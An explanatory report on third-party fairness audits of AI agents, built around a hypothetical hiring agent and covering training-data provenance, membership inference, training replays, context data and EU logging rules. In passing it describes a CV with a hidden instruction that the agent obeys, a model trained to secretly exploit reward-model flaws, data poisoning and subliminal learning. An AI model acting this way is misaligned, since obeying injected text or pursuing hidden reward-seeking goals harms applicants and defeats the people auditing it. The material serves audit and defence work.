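# Third-party audits of training data, decision logic and bias controls in AI agents

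## What a third-party audit of an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, memory and instructions to take a series of actions toward a goal with little supervision. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software, match invoices and recruit staff. In a third-party audit, a body that neither built nor uses the agent examines it against stated criteria and reports an opinion. The practice comes from financial accounting, and people applied it to automated decisions before agents existed. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the program was biased against defendants of colour.

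A fairness audit examines an agent's training data, decision logic and bias controls. Training data is everything used to set the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), including web text, human ratings, example conversations and practice tasks. Decision logic is whatever causes the agent to choose one action over another, whether or not the agent states it. A bias control is any measure meant to reduce unfair differences between groups. It may apply to the data, model, instructions or outputs, or it may consist of human review.

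A software vendor might build a hiring agent on a language model that another company trained, and sell it to employers. A recruiter gives the agent a job description, and it searches a database for candidates, screens their CVs, ranks them and schedules interviews with those at the top. Similar products exist, such as LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant. According to Fortune (2025), it turns a recruiter's notes and job descriptions into a list of qualifications and flags suitable people, and LinkedIn intends it to adapt to each recruiter's feedback. Computer Weekly reports that it searches a database of a billion members. The software company ZenML, summarising LinkedIn's engineering account, lists separate sub-agents for intake, sourcing, evaluation, outreach and screening.

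Auditors have more practice with classifiers, which make one prediction about one case, than with agents. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue that a conventional model audit is enough for a classifier that scores an application for a human to decide. They ask for more when a system holds credentials, calls tools and acts between human reviews. The hiring agent makes many small choices before anyone sees a ranking, such as which search terms to try and how many results to read. A candidate the search never returned has no score or rejection letter, and will be missing from any list of outcomes that starts at screening.

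### The parts of an audit

ISO, the international standards body, defines an audit as a systematic, independent process of gathering evidence and judging objectively how far something meets the audit criteria (as given in *Audit*, a glossary entry from ERA, the EU's railway agency). An auditor needs the criteria before starting, because without them the auditor can describe an agent but not judge it. For the hiring agent, the criteria might be a legal rule about selection rates, a published standard, or the vendor's own claim that the agent ignores age. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that train the most capable models, acknowledges that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for such systems, so the parties to an audit must agree on criteria themselves.

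The scope of an audit specifies which version of the agent, which of its steps, which jobs and which months the opinion will cover. Access is what the auditee (the organisation whose system is being audited) lets the auditor see. This can range from only the inputs and outputs to the model's weights and internal computations.

Evidence includes documents, interviews, datasets and traces. A trace is the record of one run of an agent, including its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs. Traces are the closest thing an auditor has to a ledger, but the audited system usually writes them itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the agent, its provider or its host could alter them. They also want every important record to include a statement of its coverage: whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out. Even a complete and untampered set of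 screening traces would hold no information about people the search had skipped.

Tests are the auditor's own experiments, such as sending the agent the same CV under two different names and comparing the results. The auditor forms an opinion from the evidence and tests, signs it, and sets it out in a report with the scope, the reasons and any recommendations. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing. The last step is follow-up, when the auditor returns to check whether the auditee fixed anything and whether the system is still the one described in the report.

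An audit requires evidence of what the agent did. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes auditing from auditability. Auditing means reconstructing an agent's actions, checking them against policy and assigning responsibility. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for anyone to do this. According to the paper, nobody can confidently establish compliance or responsibility in most agent systems now in use.

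### What an audit is not

A benchmark evaluation runs a system on a fixed set of tasks and reports a score. An audit may use such scores, but it also judges whether the system meets a standard, and the auditor is accountable for that judgement. A hiring agent could match CVs to jobs correctly nine times in ten and still fail an audit if its errors fall mostly on older applicants.

In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail, with few rules about how. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats this as essential for finding failures that structured procedures miss. A red team that hides an instruction in a CV and gets the hiring agent to obey it has proved that this failure can happen. Measuring how often it happens, and to whom, requires a sample.

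Certification is a decision that a system or organisation conforms to a standard, often based on an audit. In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies examine the technical documentation and development procedures of certain high-risk AI systems. Verma and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act counts hiring systems as high-risk. A certificate applies only to what its standard includes, so an information security certificate doesn't cover how an agent ranks women.

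A company's own review can be thorough, and it benefits from early access. Verma and colleagues write that outsiders seldom find such reviews credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would call a product team's examination of its own work an evaluation or an assurance exercise, not an audit.

Auditors call a company's review of itself a first-party audit, even when an outside firm conducts it on the company's behalf. ISO (2025) uses the term "second-party audit" for an organisation's audit of its suppliers, such as when the employer examines the vendor or the vendor examines the model's developer. A third party is independent of these relationships and is neither maker nor customer.

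Researchers also use "audit" in a looser sense. In *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and co-author of the book *Auditing AI*, describes auditing as a way to work out how a system behaves by probing it systematically, without direct access to its internals. Such studies provide one kind of evidence and don't require the auditee's cooperation.

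### Who holds the pieces of an agent

The developer trains the model, the builder turns it into an agent, and the deployer uses the agent on real people or tasks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes nearly the same division in the EU's AI Act, between model providers, system providers and deployers, and notes that system providers depend on assurances from upstream about how the model behaves.

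Ghanem and Al-Bander list the technical components that an AI system's behaviour depends on: the model, the data for fine-tuning and alignment (later training that adapts a model and shapes its conduct), the tools and connectors, the guardrails, and the hosting environment. An agent also has instructions and usually a memory. In the hiring case, the developer holds the weights, the pretraining text and the human ratings. The vendor holds the instructions, the code that links the steps, the search tool, any training examples of its own and probably most of the traces. The employer holds the job descriptions, the applicants' records and the settings that determine when a person must approve something, and it knows who got the job.

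Much of what the employer holds is context data, which is whatever an agent reads while working, such as instructions, retrieved documents, memory and tool results. It shapes decisions without changing the model's weights. An auditor can easily misclassify it. For example, a recruiter's feedback is context data when the agent stores it in memory, but it becomes training data if the vendor later trains a model on it, and the auditor then has to look for it in the vendor's records.

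So no single auditee can give an auditor access to the whole system. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, for example, businesses make their own agents by filling in templates. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, describes each Breeze agent as a joint product that neither HubSpot nor the customer fully controls. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, the customer cannot inspect the underlying model, and the model belongs to OpenAI. ChatGPT Agent is simpler to audit in this respect because OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it. Few builders control both. Almost all the agents in the survey rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, and nine of the 30 let the user choose among model providers. Applicants to two employers could therefore encounter the same vendor's agent running on different models.

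The questions for a hiring agent divide up accordingly.

| | Developer (the model company) | Builder (the vendor) | Deployer (the employer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which text, ratings and practice tasks set the weights? Did they include CVs or past hiring decisions? | Did you train the model further, and on whose hiring decisions? Which groups do the examples cover? | Did you hand over old applications or recruiters' feedback for training? |
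| Decision logic | Which model version served the agent, and when did it change? What do you know about how it treats names, ages or gaps in a CV? | What do the instructions ask for? How does the agent choose search terms and cut-offs? Do the traces cover every step? | What job description and settings did you enter? How often do recruiters overrule the ranking? |
| Bias controls | What did you do in training to reduce unequal treatment, and how did you test it? | Does the agent remove names before the model reads a CV? What checks the ranking before it goes out? | Does a person look at the rejections, or only at the shortlist? Do you keep results by group? |

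Answers in one column often depend on those in another. For example, a vendor may truthfully report that its agent removes names, but an auditor has to examine the model's behaviour to find out whether schools and postcodes reveal the same information.

### From engagement to follow-up

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a prototype of the whole procedure and tried it on two systems. They prefer the word "assurance" because they associate audits with finding fault after the event, and they want to examine how people build a system as well as what it produces. Their procedure still ends with an outsider's opinion of the system against criteria, so it is an audit as defined here. They piloted it on a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees, and on a tool for allocating housing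 assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people. The paper describes neither tool as an agent. Two members of the research team ran the pilots, and six practitioners, recruited through the team's contacts and their referrals, commented on the design. The study provides decent evidence about where such work runs into difficulty, but no evidence about whether it makes systems fairer.

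The first obstacle is that organisations may not agree to an audit. One of the six, a lawyer at a car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. If the employer does engage an auditor for its hiring agent, their contract sets the scope and each side's duties. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors also write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see results. The contract does not bind the vendor or the model's developer, so the auditor needs terms with them too.

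Next the auditor finds people who know about the system. The prototype calls for named individuals in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and members of affected communities. "Developers" and "deployers" here mean individuals, though elsewhere in the field they mean companies. In both pilots the staff had changed. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and several interviewees had filled more than one role, which made it hard to tell who had been responsible for what. One end user found the questions so far from their usual thinking that they doubted they had helped. For the hiring agent, these people would be spread across three companies, and rejected candidates may not know that an agent was involved.

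Interviews in the pilots took an hour or two each and covered the system's life from the decision to use AI through to monitoring. They revealed that the document tool was built largely because managers were eager to be seen doing something with AI, with little evidence that it was feasible, and that the housing tool's user had no way to learn its downstream effects. The auditor is then supposed to collect the data, code, models and documentation, but Kim and colleagues did not collect the data, performance records or documentation for either system. This is the most serious gap in the test, because interviews cannot establish whether a system is biased, even when they reveal that nobody checked.

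To grade what they find, auditors using the prototype fill in a matrix of 41 items. Each item gets one mark for process and another for outcomes, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". These marks then convert into one of four opinions:

1. inadequate access to judge;
2. adequate access, but the system falls short of baseline expectations;
3. baseline met, without evidence of best practice;
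4. best practice met.

If the auditor cannot rate even one item for lack of access, that item's whole stage gets grade 1, and one stage at grade 1 gives the whole system grade 1. If the vendor and the employer give the auditor full access but the model's developer will not describe its data, the hiring agent gets the same overall grade as if all three had refused. The report template also shows the stages separately, which a reader would need to tell these cases apart. Three of the practitioners thought the framework needed changes for companies that use somebody else's model, such as adding a role for "integrators" or using different stages.

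*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends going further than a grade for inadequate access. If a company withholds access without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, with arbitration for disputes. This puts pressure on a company that is hiding something, but in a chain of three companies it could also penalise a vendor whose supplier withholds access.

Before the report is final, the auditee sees the draft and may correct factual errors or supply missing context, and the auditor keeps a record of the objections and replies. The auditor then makes recommendations, which in the prototype come from the next level up in the matrix, and a later engagement checks whether the organisation has acted on them. The agent may change before then. Within a month of the signature, the developer can replace the model, the vendor can rewrite the instructions and the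 employer can change a setting. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that each certification state the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and configuration, and that it lapse or drop a level when they change materially. There is no consensus yet on what counts as a material change.

### How many agents disclose outside testing

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers information up to 31 December 2025, found no public information about third-party testing for 23 of its 30 agents. It documents such testing for three agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The other four fall between these two groups. Disclosure can be partial. HubSpot, for example, names a firm that tried to break into Breeze but gives neither the method nor the results. The index also found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and only four had a system card (a developer's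 published account of a system's tests and risks) written for the agent itself and not just for the model inside.

These figures measure disclosure, so they may miss vendors that had their agents tested without disclosing it. The researchers read public documents and ran no tests of their own. They gave companies four weeks to send corrections, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Testing also requires less than an audit, since a tester need not apply any criteria or sign an opinion.

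Enterprise agents, the category nearest to hiring agents, had the most missing safety information, with 66% of entries blank against 44% for chat agents. Their makers tend to point instead to certificates for data security and legal compliance, and only five of the 30 agents in the survey had no recorded compliance standard. An employer choosing a hiring agent is therefore quite likely to receive a certificate but no findings about which applicants the agent rejects. The survey excludes agents made for a single field, so it has no figures on dedicated hiring agents.

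## What an auditor can establish about training data

An auditor examining what an agent learned from has four separate questions to answer: where the data came from, whom and what it represents, whether the developer trained the model on the data it showed the auditor, and what the model learned from it. An auditee can have a good answer to one and none to the rest. For example, the vendor of the hiring agent might hold a licence for every CV in its example set, even though nine in ten came from men. Most methods for answering these questions work far better on a vendor's few thousand examples than on the web text the developer used to build the model.

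### Where the data came from

Auditors begin with provenance records, which list each dataset's source, who collected it, why and with what permission, and any later changes. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a standard form for these records, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet answers a fixed set of questions about the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, labelling and suitable uses.

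*Checklist for AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell's 2023 report for the European Data Protection Board, has the auditor check whether the organisation documents its sources, justifies the characteristics of its training data, and has a policy for keeping a sample of that data for audit. Data protection law limits how long a company may hold personal data, so without that sample, an auditor who arrives two years after training may have no training data to examine.

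Companies often keep such records badly. Verma and colleagues report that developers working on several projects tend to regard documentation as slow and optional, and that inaccuracies are a particular problem in datasets from outside suppliers. What outsiders can learn also depends on the kind of model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, whose users cannot trace how they were made, from open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, whose makers publish the weights but keep the data secret to varying degrees. A few projects, such as OLMo and Pythia, also release the data and the training recipe. Almost all prominent agents rely on closed models, so an auditor of the hiring agent may get a full record from the vendor but only a thin one from the model's developer.

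Even a full record is only a claim by the company. An auditor can compare it with licences, invoices and the logs of the program that downloaded the web pages, and can ask for a hash of every file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file gives a different code. Matching hashes prove that the auditor is looking at the same files the company registered earlier, but not that the company trained on them.

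### Whom and what the data represents

Suppose the vendor fine-tuned its agent on 10,000 old applications, each labelled with whether a recruiter rated the applicant suitable. The auditor counts the applicants in each group and how many of them were rated suitable. If recruiters rated 2,400 of 8,000 men and 300 of 2,000 women suitable, the rates are 30% for men and 15% for women. Adding 6,000 more applications from women, with the same share rated suitable, would even out the numbers of men and women but leave the gap in the rates unchanged.

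A gap in the labels may reflect differences between the applicants or the judgments of the recruiters, and the count can't show which. To find out, the auditor needs a label check. The auditor removes names and other signs of sex from a random sample of the applications, has independent recruiters rate them again, and compares the new ratings with the old. If the ratings differ mostly for women whom the original recruiters rejected, the labels are at fault. A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing, as when a health-care program used the cost of people's past care to judge how ill they were.

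The size of the sample limits what such a check can find. With 400 applications, the auditor can estimate the rate of disagreement to within about five percentage points. But if only 6% of applicants are over 55, the sample will contain about 24 of them, and the margin of error for that group will be about 20 points. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample from each small group.

None of this carries over easily to pretraining text. A web page has no applicant, label or age field. An auditor can count how often "engineer" appears near "he" and near "she", but nobody knows how to predict shortlists from that count. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the collection of training data and its coverage of social groups as commonly overlooked in model development. It is also hard to decide which population a general-purpose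 model's data should represent, since the developer doesn't know whether a customer will use the model to screen nurses in Leeds or welders in Texas.

### What EU and Californian law gives an auditor

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets legal duties on the provenance and representativeness of data for high-risk systems, which include hiring systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must have data management practices that cover where their data came from, the original purpose of any personal data, how they labelled and cleaned the data, and what they assume it measures. They must examine it for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps against those they find, and identify gaps in the data. The datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently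 representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also have statistical properties suited to the groups on whom the system will be used.

This gives an auditor criteria that the auditor of an agent otherwise has to negotiate. But the article sets no figure for "sufficiently" and provides no way to verify that the provider trained on the data it describes. It also doesn't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment delays the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, with hiring systems in the earlier group.

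The article is also hard to apply to agents. If developing a system involves no model training, the article's rules cover only the testing data. A vendor that writes instructions for somebody else's model might argue that this limit applies to it, even though another company trained the model. According to the Commission's plain-language summary, the requirements apply to all datasets in high-risk systems, but this is broader than the article itself, and the summary is not binding.

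Counting the members of each group in training data requires knowing who belongs to it. The amendment moved the rule on using sensitive data for this purpose into a new provision, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. Providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic data, would serve. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the permission now extends to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, and legislators kept the strict necessity test that the Commission had wanted to relax. One condition is that other parties must not receive or access the data. On a plain reading, this bars third-party auditors from seeing the data, so they may have to write the counting program, let the vendor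 run it and accept the totals. Sex and age are not on the list of sensitive categories, so the restriction doesn't affect those counts.

Developers of general-purpose models also have to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents its form as a "common minimal baseline". Developers must use it to report the kinds of sources, their approximate sizes and the web domains that supplied the most text. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and older ones have until 2 August 2027, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data site. California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the datasets contain personal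 information and whether the developer used synthetic data.

Public summaries of training data help people, especially copyright holders, enforce their rights. An auditor can use them to catch contradictions, such as a source that appears in the public summary but not in the private records. They don't include counts of people by group, labels, or lists of individual documents. An auditor also has to trust that they are complete.

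### Whether the developer trained the model on that data

A developer could show an auditor a clean dataset but train the model on a different one, or on the same one with additions. An auditor can investigate this with membership inference, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether a particular document was in its training data. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probabilities for the text it uses. An unusually high probability for a document is therefore evidence that the model trained on it. Some text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it, so stronger methods compare the model's probabilities with those of a reference model that never trained on the document.

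Researchers often grade tests of whether a document was in a model's training data by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. To test one of the strongest known methods fairly, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters. On models trained on their text once, as is common in large training runs, the best AUC was 0.699. Repetition made detection easier, with AUC rising from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model was trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

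A better-controlled experiment used OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's data and training recipe. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-billion-token stage that follows the model's main pretraining. They made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert into the training text. The institute's own run, whose data was otherwise identical, served as a better reference than any real auditor would have.

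For text that was new to the model, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85% of pairs, so a single exposure has a measurable effect, but the effect is rarely enough to identify the document. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of documents outside the training data, the basic test caught 3.8% of the training documents. A refined score caught 8.8%, or 31.4% with a separate threshold for each type of document. Suppose an auditor uses the basic test on 10,000 documents, of which 500 were in the training data. The test would correctly flag 19 of the 500 and wrongly flag 95 of the other 9,500, so five in six flags would be wrong.

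Groups of documents are much easier to detect than single documents. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues estimate an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number rises to 87 pairs if the reference is the published version of the model from before the training stage they studied, which an outsider could obtain. Documents that appeared four to eight times could be detected individually. The test depends on comparing similar documents. When the researchers compared 13 scientific papers that had never been in the training text with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The experiment covers one small model and one stage of training, so the exact numbers may not transfer to larger models.

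*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes a procedure for testing whether documents were in a model's training data. The auditor cuts each document into chunks, scores every chunk, and combines the scores so that a strong signal in one passage is not averaged away. The result is then compared with scores for documents known not to have been in the training data. There are separate tests for a single document and for a whole collection. A third test lists the documents most likely to have been in training, and the auditor can cap the expected share of documents listed wrongly. All of this requires the probability of every token, which many commercial services do not return. The auditor also needs some documents whose status is already certain, which the developer may have to supply.

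Auditors can more easily detect data used in a vendor's own training. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a review of such attacks, reports that they are markedly more effective on fine-tuned models than on pretrained ones. An employer that suspects the vendor of training on its applicants' CVs therefore has a reasonable chance of finding out. It would have a better chance if it had held back a random share of the CVs before handing over the rest, because the auditor could then compare two sets that differ systematically only in whether the vendor received them.

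Membership inference can show that a document was in the training data, but it can't show that a dataset is complete, which an auditor needs to know when a developer claims it is. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure by which a developer can convince an outsider that certain data produced certain weights. In the paper's version, the developer hands over a transcript of the training, which includes the data in order, the code, and copies of the weights saved along the way (checkpoints). The auditor reruns a few short stretches to see whether each leads from one checkpoint to the next. Models predict text best just after training on it, so the auditor can also test whether each checkpoint does best on the data that supposedly came immediately before it. The developer has to fix the random starting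 weights and the order of the data in advance, so that it can't work backwards from the finished model to construct a false, innocent-looking history.

These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. Choi and colleagues accept that checks this light are almost certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few items. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds two limits. The developer must disclose confidential data, weights and code, and the protocol doesn't work where nobody knows all the data before training starts, as in reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap for agents, because developers often train them by reinforcement learning on practice tasks, and the model generates much of the data as it attempts them.

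Reruns are also inexact. Computers round when they add, and different chips add in different orders, so a rerun gives slightly different weights even if the developer was honest, and the auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies. Donaghy and colleagues eliminated these by fixing the order of every sum in the training of OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can replay any step on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. No single machine could replay the whole run, so they want many auditors to replay a few steps each. Training was about five times slower than with standard software. They acknowledge that the method doesn't remove biases from a model, but it lets an auditor be sure which data any biases came from.

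A vendor may pay another firm to do its fine-tuning, and then needs to know whether the firm did the work as agreed. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, have that firm seal its records before the auditor chooses at random which steps to replay. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor replays *s* of them, the chance of hitting at least one false step is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

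where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* things from *n*. In a run of 200 steps of which the auditor replays 10, the chance is 5% with one false step, 23% with five and 41% with ten. The auditor can improve the odds by concentrating on steps whose reported figures look odd. In the researchers' trials this cut the time for an audit by 49% and 67% for two kinds of cheating that disturbed the figures. It cost 38% more than plain random sampling when the cheat left the figures looking normal. Harmful data that the firm has openly declared is outside the system's scope, since replaying would only confirm that the firm trained on it.

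For a hiring agent that runs on a large commercial model, the auditor can use these protocols only if the developer kept the transcript and will let the auditor see it.

### What the model learned from it

Training on some documents also affects how a model handles others. In the OLMo experiment, including some scientific papers in the training text made it easier for the model to predict papers that were never in it. This effect was almost twice as large as the extra gain from including a paper itself. So an auditor can't work out what a model learned just by looking at a list of its training documents.

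The most direct method is to train the model twice, with and without some part of the data, and compare how the two versions behave. A vendor can usually afford this for fine-tuning. It could, for example, leave out the applications from one employer and see whether older applicants move up the ranking. Repeating pretraining costs too much, so auditors test the finished model, by sending it cases or examining its internal computations, and then search the data for the cause of what they find.

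Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested such a search as a game. They gave a language model the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. First they trained it on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of those flaws. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim and not just a set of habits.

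Four teams who knew nothing about this then investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams looked for odd behaviour, or for suspicious patterns in the model's internal computations, and searched the training data for related text, which led them to the invented documents.

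This is good evidence that searching the data gives an auditor an advantage, but the size of that advantage is unknown. The losing team lacked both the weights and the data, and it was the only team in that position. The data also contained documents that stated the objective explicitly, whereas a preference for younger applicants in a vendor's old hiring data would appear only as a pattern across thousands of decisions.

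For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI agent investigate them with various tools. The agent succeeded more often on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it than on models that had learned it from demonstrations, which make up most fine-tuning data for agents. Several tools that did well when tested alone were of little help to the agent, so an auditor with access to a model's internals may not make good use of it.

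### From clean data to a fair agent

A vendor that has passed a data audit may want to say that its agent is fair because its data is clean. If "clean" means that the data contains nothing a competent reader would object to, the argument has four premises:

1. The data the auditor saw is the data that set the weights.
2. The auditor's inspection would have found anything objectionable in it.
3. A model learns no unfair tendency from data with nothing objectionable in it.
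4. A model with no unfair tendency makes a fair agent.

The assumption that the auditor saw the real training data holds for OPEN-1B and for a vendor's small dataset with sealed records and replays. For most commercial models, the auditor has only the developer's word that the data is real.

How well inspection works depends on how common the fault is. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to implant a behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number hardly changed with model size, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. The implanted behaviour, producing nonsense in certain circumstances, was harmless.

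Suppose 250 such documents sit among 100 million and an auditor reads 10,000 at random. Each document the auditor draws has a chance of 250 in 100 million, or 0.0000025, of being one of them. The chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0000025)^10,000 ≈ 0.025,

or about 2.5%. For a 95% chance the auditor would have to read about 1.2 million documents. At a minute each, that is 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's work, and the auditor would still need to recognise the document on reaching it. Software can search all 100 million, provided the auditor knows what to search for. Sampling is much better at finding common faults. If one document in a hundred repeats a stereotype about older workers, the same 10,000 documents will include about a hundred examples.

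In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that data that looks harmless can still teach a model harmful behaviour. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write thousands of lists of numbers. They removed any list that broke a strict format and trained a "student" model on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. A student also learned to give harmful answers from the number lists of a teacher that gave them, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations. Another language model could not reliably detect the trait when asked to look for it in the lists.

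The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which limits the danger and gives an auditor reason to ask whether the models are related. If the vendor used one model to write example assessments of candidates and trained a related model on them, a bias in the first could pass to the second even if the assessments look reasonable. The study did not test bias in hiring, so this is only a possibility for the hiring agent. It is still a good reason for provenance records to name the model that generated any synthetic data, and for the auditor to test that model too.

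Even if the training data is clean, the agent may not be fair, because its decisions also depend on its instructions, its tools and what it reads during a task. A data audit can still help explain problems found in testing. If tests show that the agent rejects older applicants too often, the data may reveal why, and whether the vendor should correct its labels or look for the cause elsewhere.

### Why context data needs its own audit

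Two employers could use the same hiring agent, with identical weights, and get different shortlists. One employer's job description might ask for a "digital native", which tends to put off or exclude older people. At the other, a recruiter might turn down three candidates with career gaps, and the agent might store a note that this recruiter prefers unbroken employment. The agent would then rank parents who took time off to raise children lower for that recruiter. The description and the note are context data, so no datasheet or training transcript would include them, and retraining the model would not remove them.

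The law mostly doesn't cover this material either. Article 10 covers data for training, validation and testing, and the public summaries cover what went into the model. Article 10 comes closest where it requires providers to look for bias, especially "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". That wording fits an agent whose memory fills up with reactions to its own rankings, but the duty applies only to those three kinds of dataset.

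An auditor can ask much the same questions about context data as about training data, and some are easier to answer. To establish provenance, the auditor needs to know who wrote each instruction, who can edit the memory, and which version the agent read on a given day. To check representativeness, the auditor can count the candidates from each group in the database, because a group that is scarce there will be scarce on every shortlist however fairly the agent ranks. If the traces are complete, the auditor can read them to see whether the agent used the data, whereas training data would require statistical inference. To find out what difference an item made, the auditor can delete it and run the agent again, which takes minutes, while retraining a model could take weeks.

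The harder part is that context data changes constantly and differs from one user to the next, so the auditor has to sample the agent's runs rather than files. Suppose 200 recruiters each ran the agent 20 times last month, and the note about career gaps is stored in memory for only one of them. An auditor who reads 200 of the 4,000 traces at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of that recruiter's runs. Reading the latest trace from each recruiter takes the same effort and is certain to include one of those runs.

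## How an auditor tests why an agent decided as it did

An auditor can see in a trace that the hiring agent opened the note about career gaps, but that doesn't establish that the note is why a particular applicant ranked fortieth. To find out why, the auditor has to distinguish between the written policy, the agent's stated reasons and the causes of its decision.

The written policy is what people told the agent to do, in its instructions and in the code around the model. The stated reasons are what the agent writes, either for the recruiter or in its chain of thought, the steps a model writes out before it answers or acts. The causes are the factors that would have changed the decision had they been different. Here, "decision logic" means only the causes, and "faithfulness" means how closely the stated reasons match them.

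An agent's instructions, its explanation for a decision and the actual causes of that decision can all differ. The vendor's instructions might tell the agent to ignore age, and the agent might reject an applicant for lacking recent experience with cloud software. But if the agent accepts the same CV once the auditor changes the graduation year from 1989 to 2015, the year was one cause of the rejection.

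### What each source of evidence shows

Part of an agent is ordinary software, and an auditor can explain that part's decisions by reading the code. If the code discards every candidate whom the model scores below 70, the auditor knows why no recruiter saw a candidate who scored 69. Instructions to the model are less conclusive evidence, because the model may follow them only partly or not at all. They still show what the builder intended, and an auditor may find a bad policy in them, such as a preference for recent graduates.

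Traces show the order of events and are most useful for ruling causes out. If the agent never opened a candidate's portfolio, nothing in the portfolio counted against the candidate. Confirming a cause is harder, because an agent can open a document without using it.

A counterfactual test can show that a feature affected a decision even if the feature doesn't appear in the trace, and the auditor needs only black-box access to run it. The test doesn't show how the feature affected the decision, and the result holds only for the kinds of case the auditor tried.

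An auditor with white-box access can look for the causes of a decision in the model's internal computations. For example, the auditor can find the model's internal representation of an applicant's sex and suppress it to see whether the decision changes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Karvonen and Marks as confirming that models' internal representations of demographic groups drive biases in hiring decisions. Auditors can also use lie-detection probes to check the same computations for signs of deception. A vendor that rents a closed model can't give an auditor white-box access because it doesn't have the weights.

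### What the EU AI Act requires a system to log

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, will start to apply to hiring systems in 2027.

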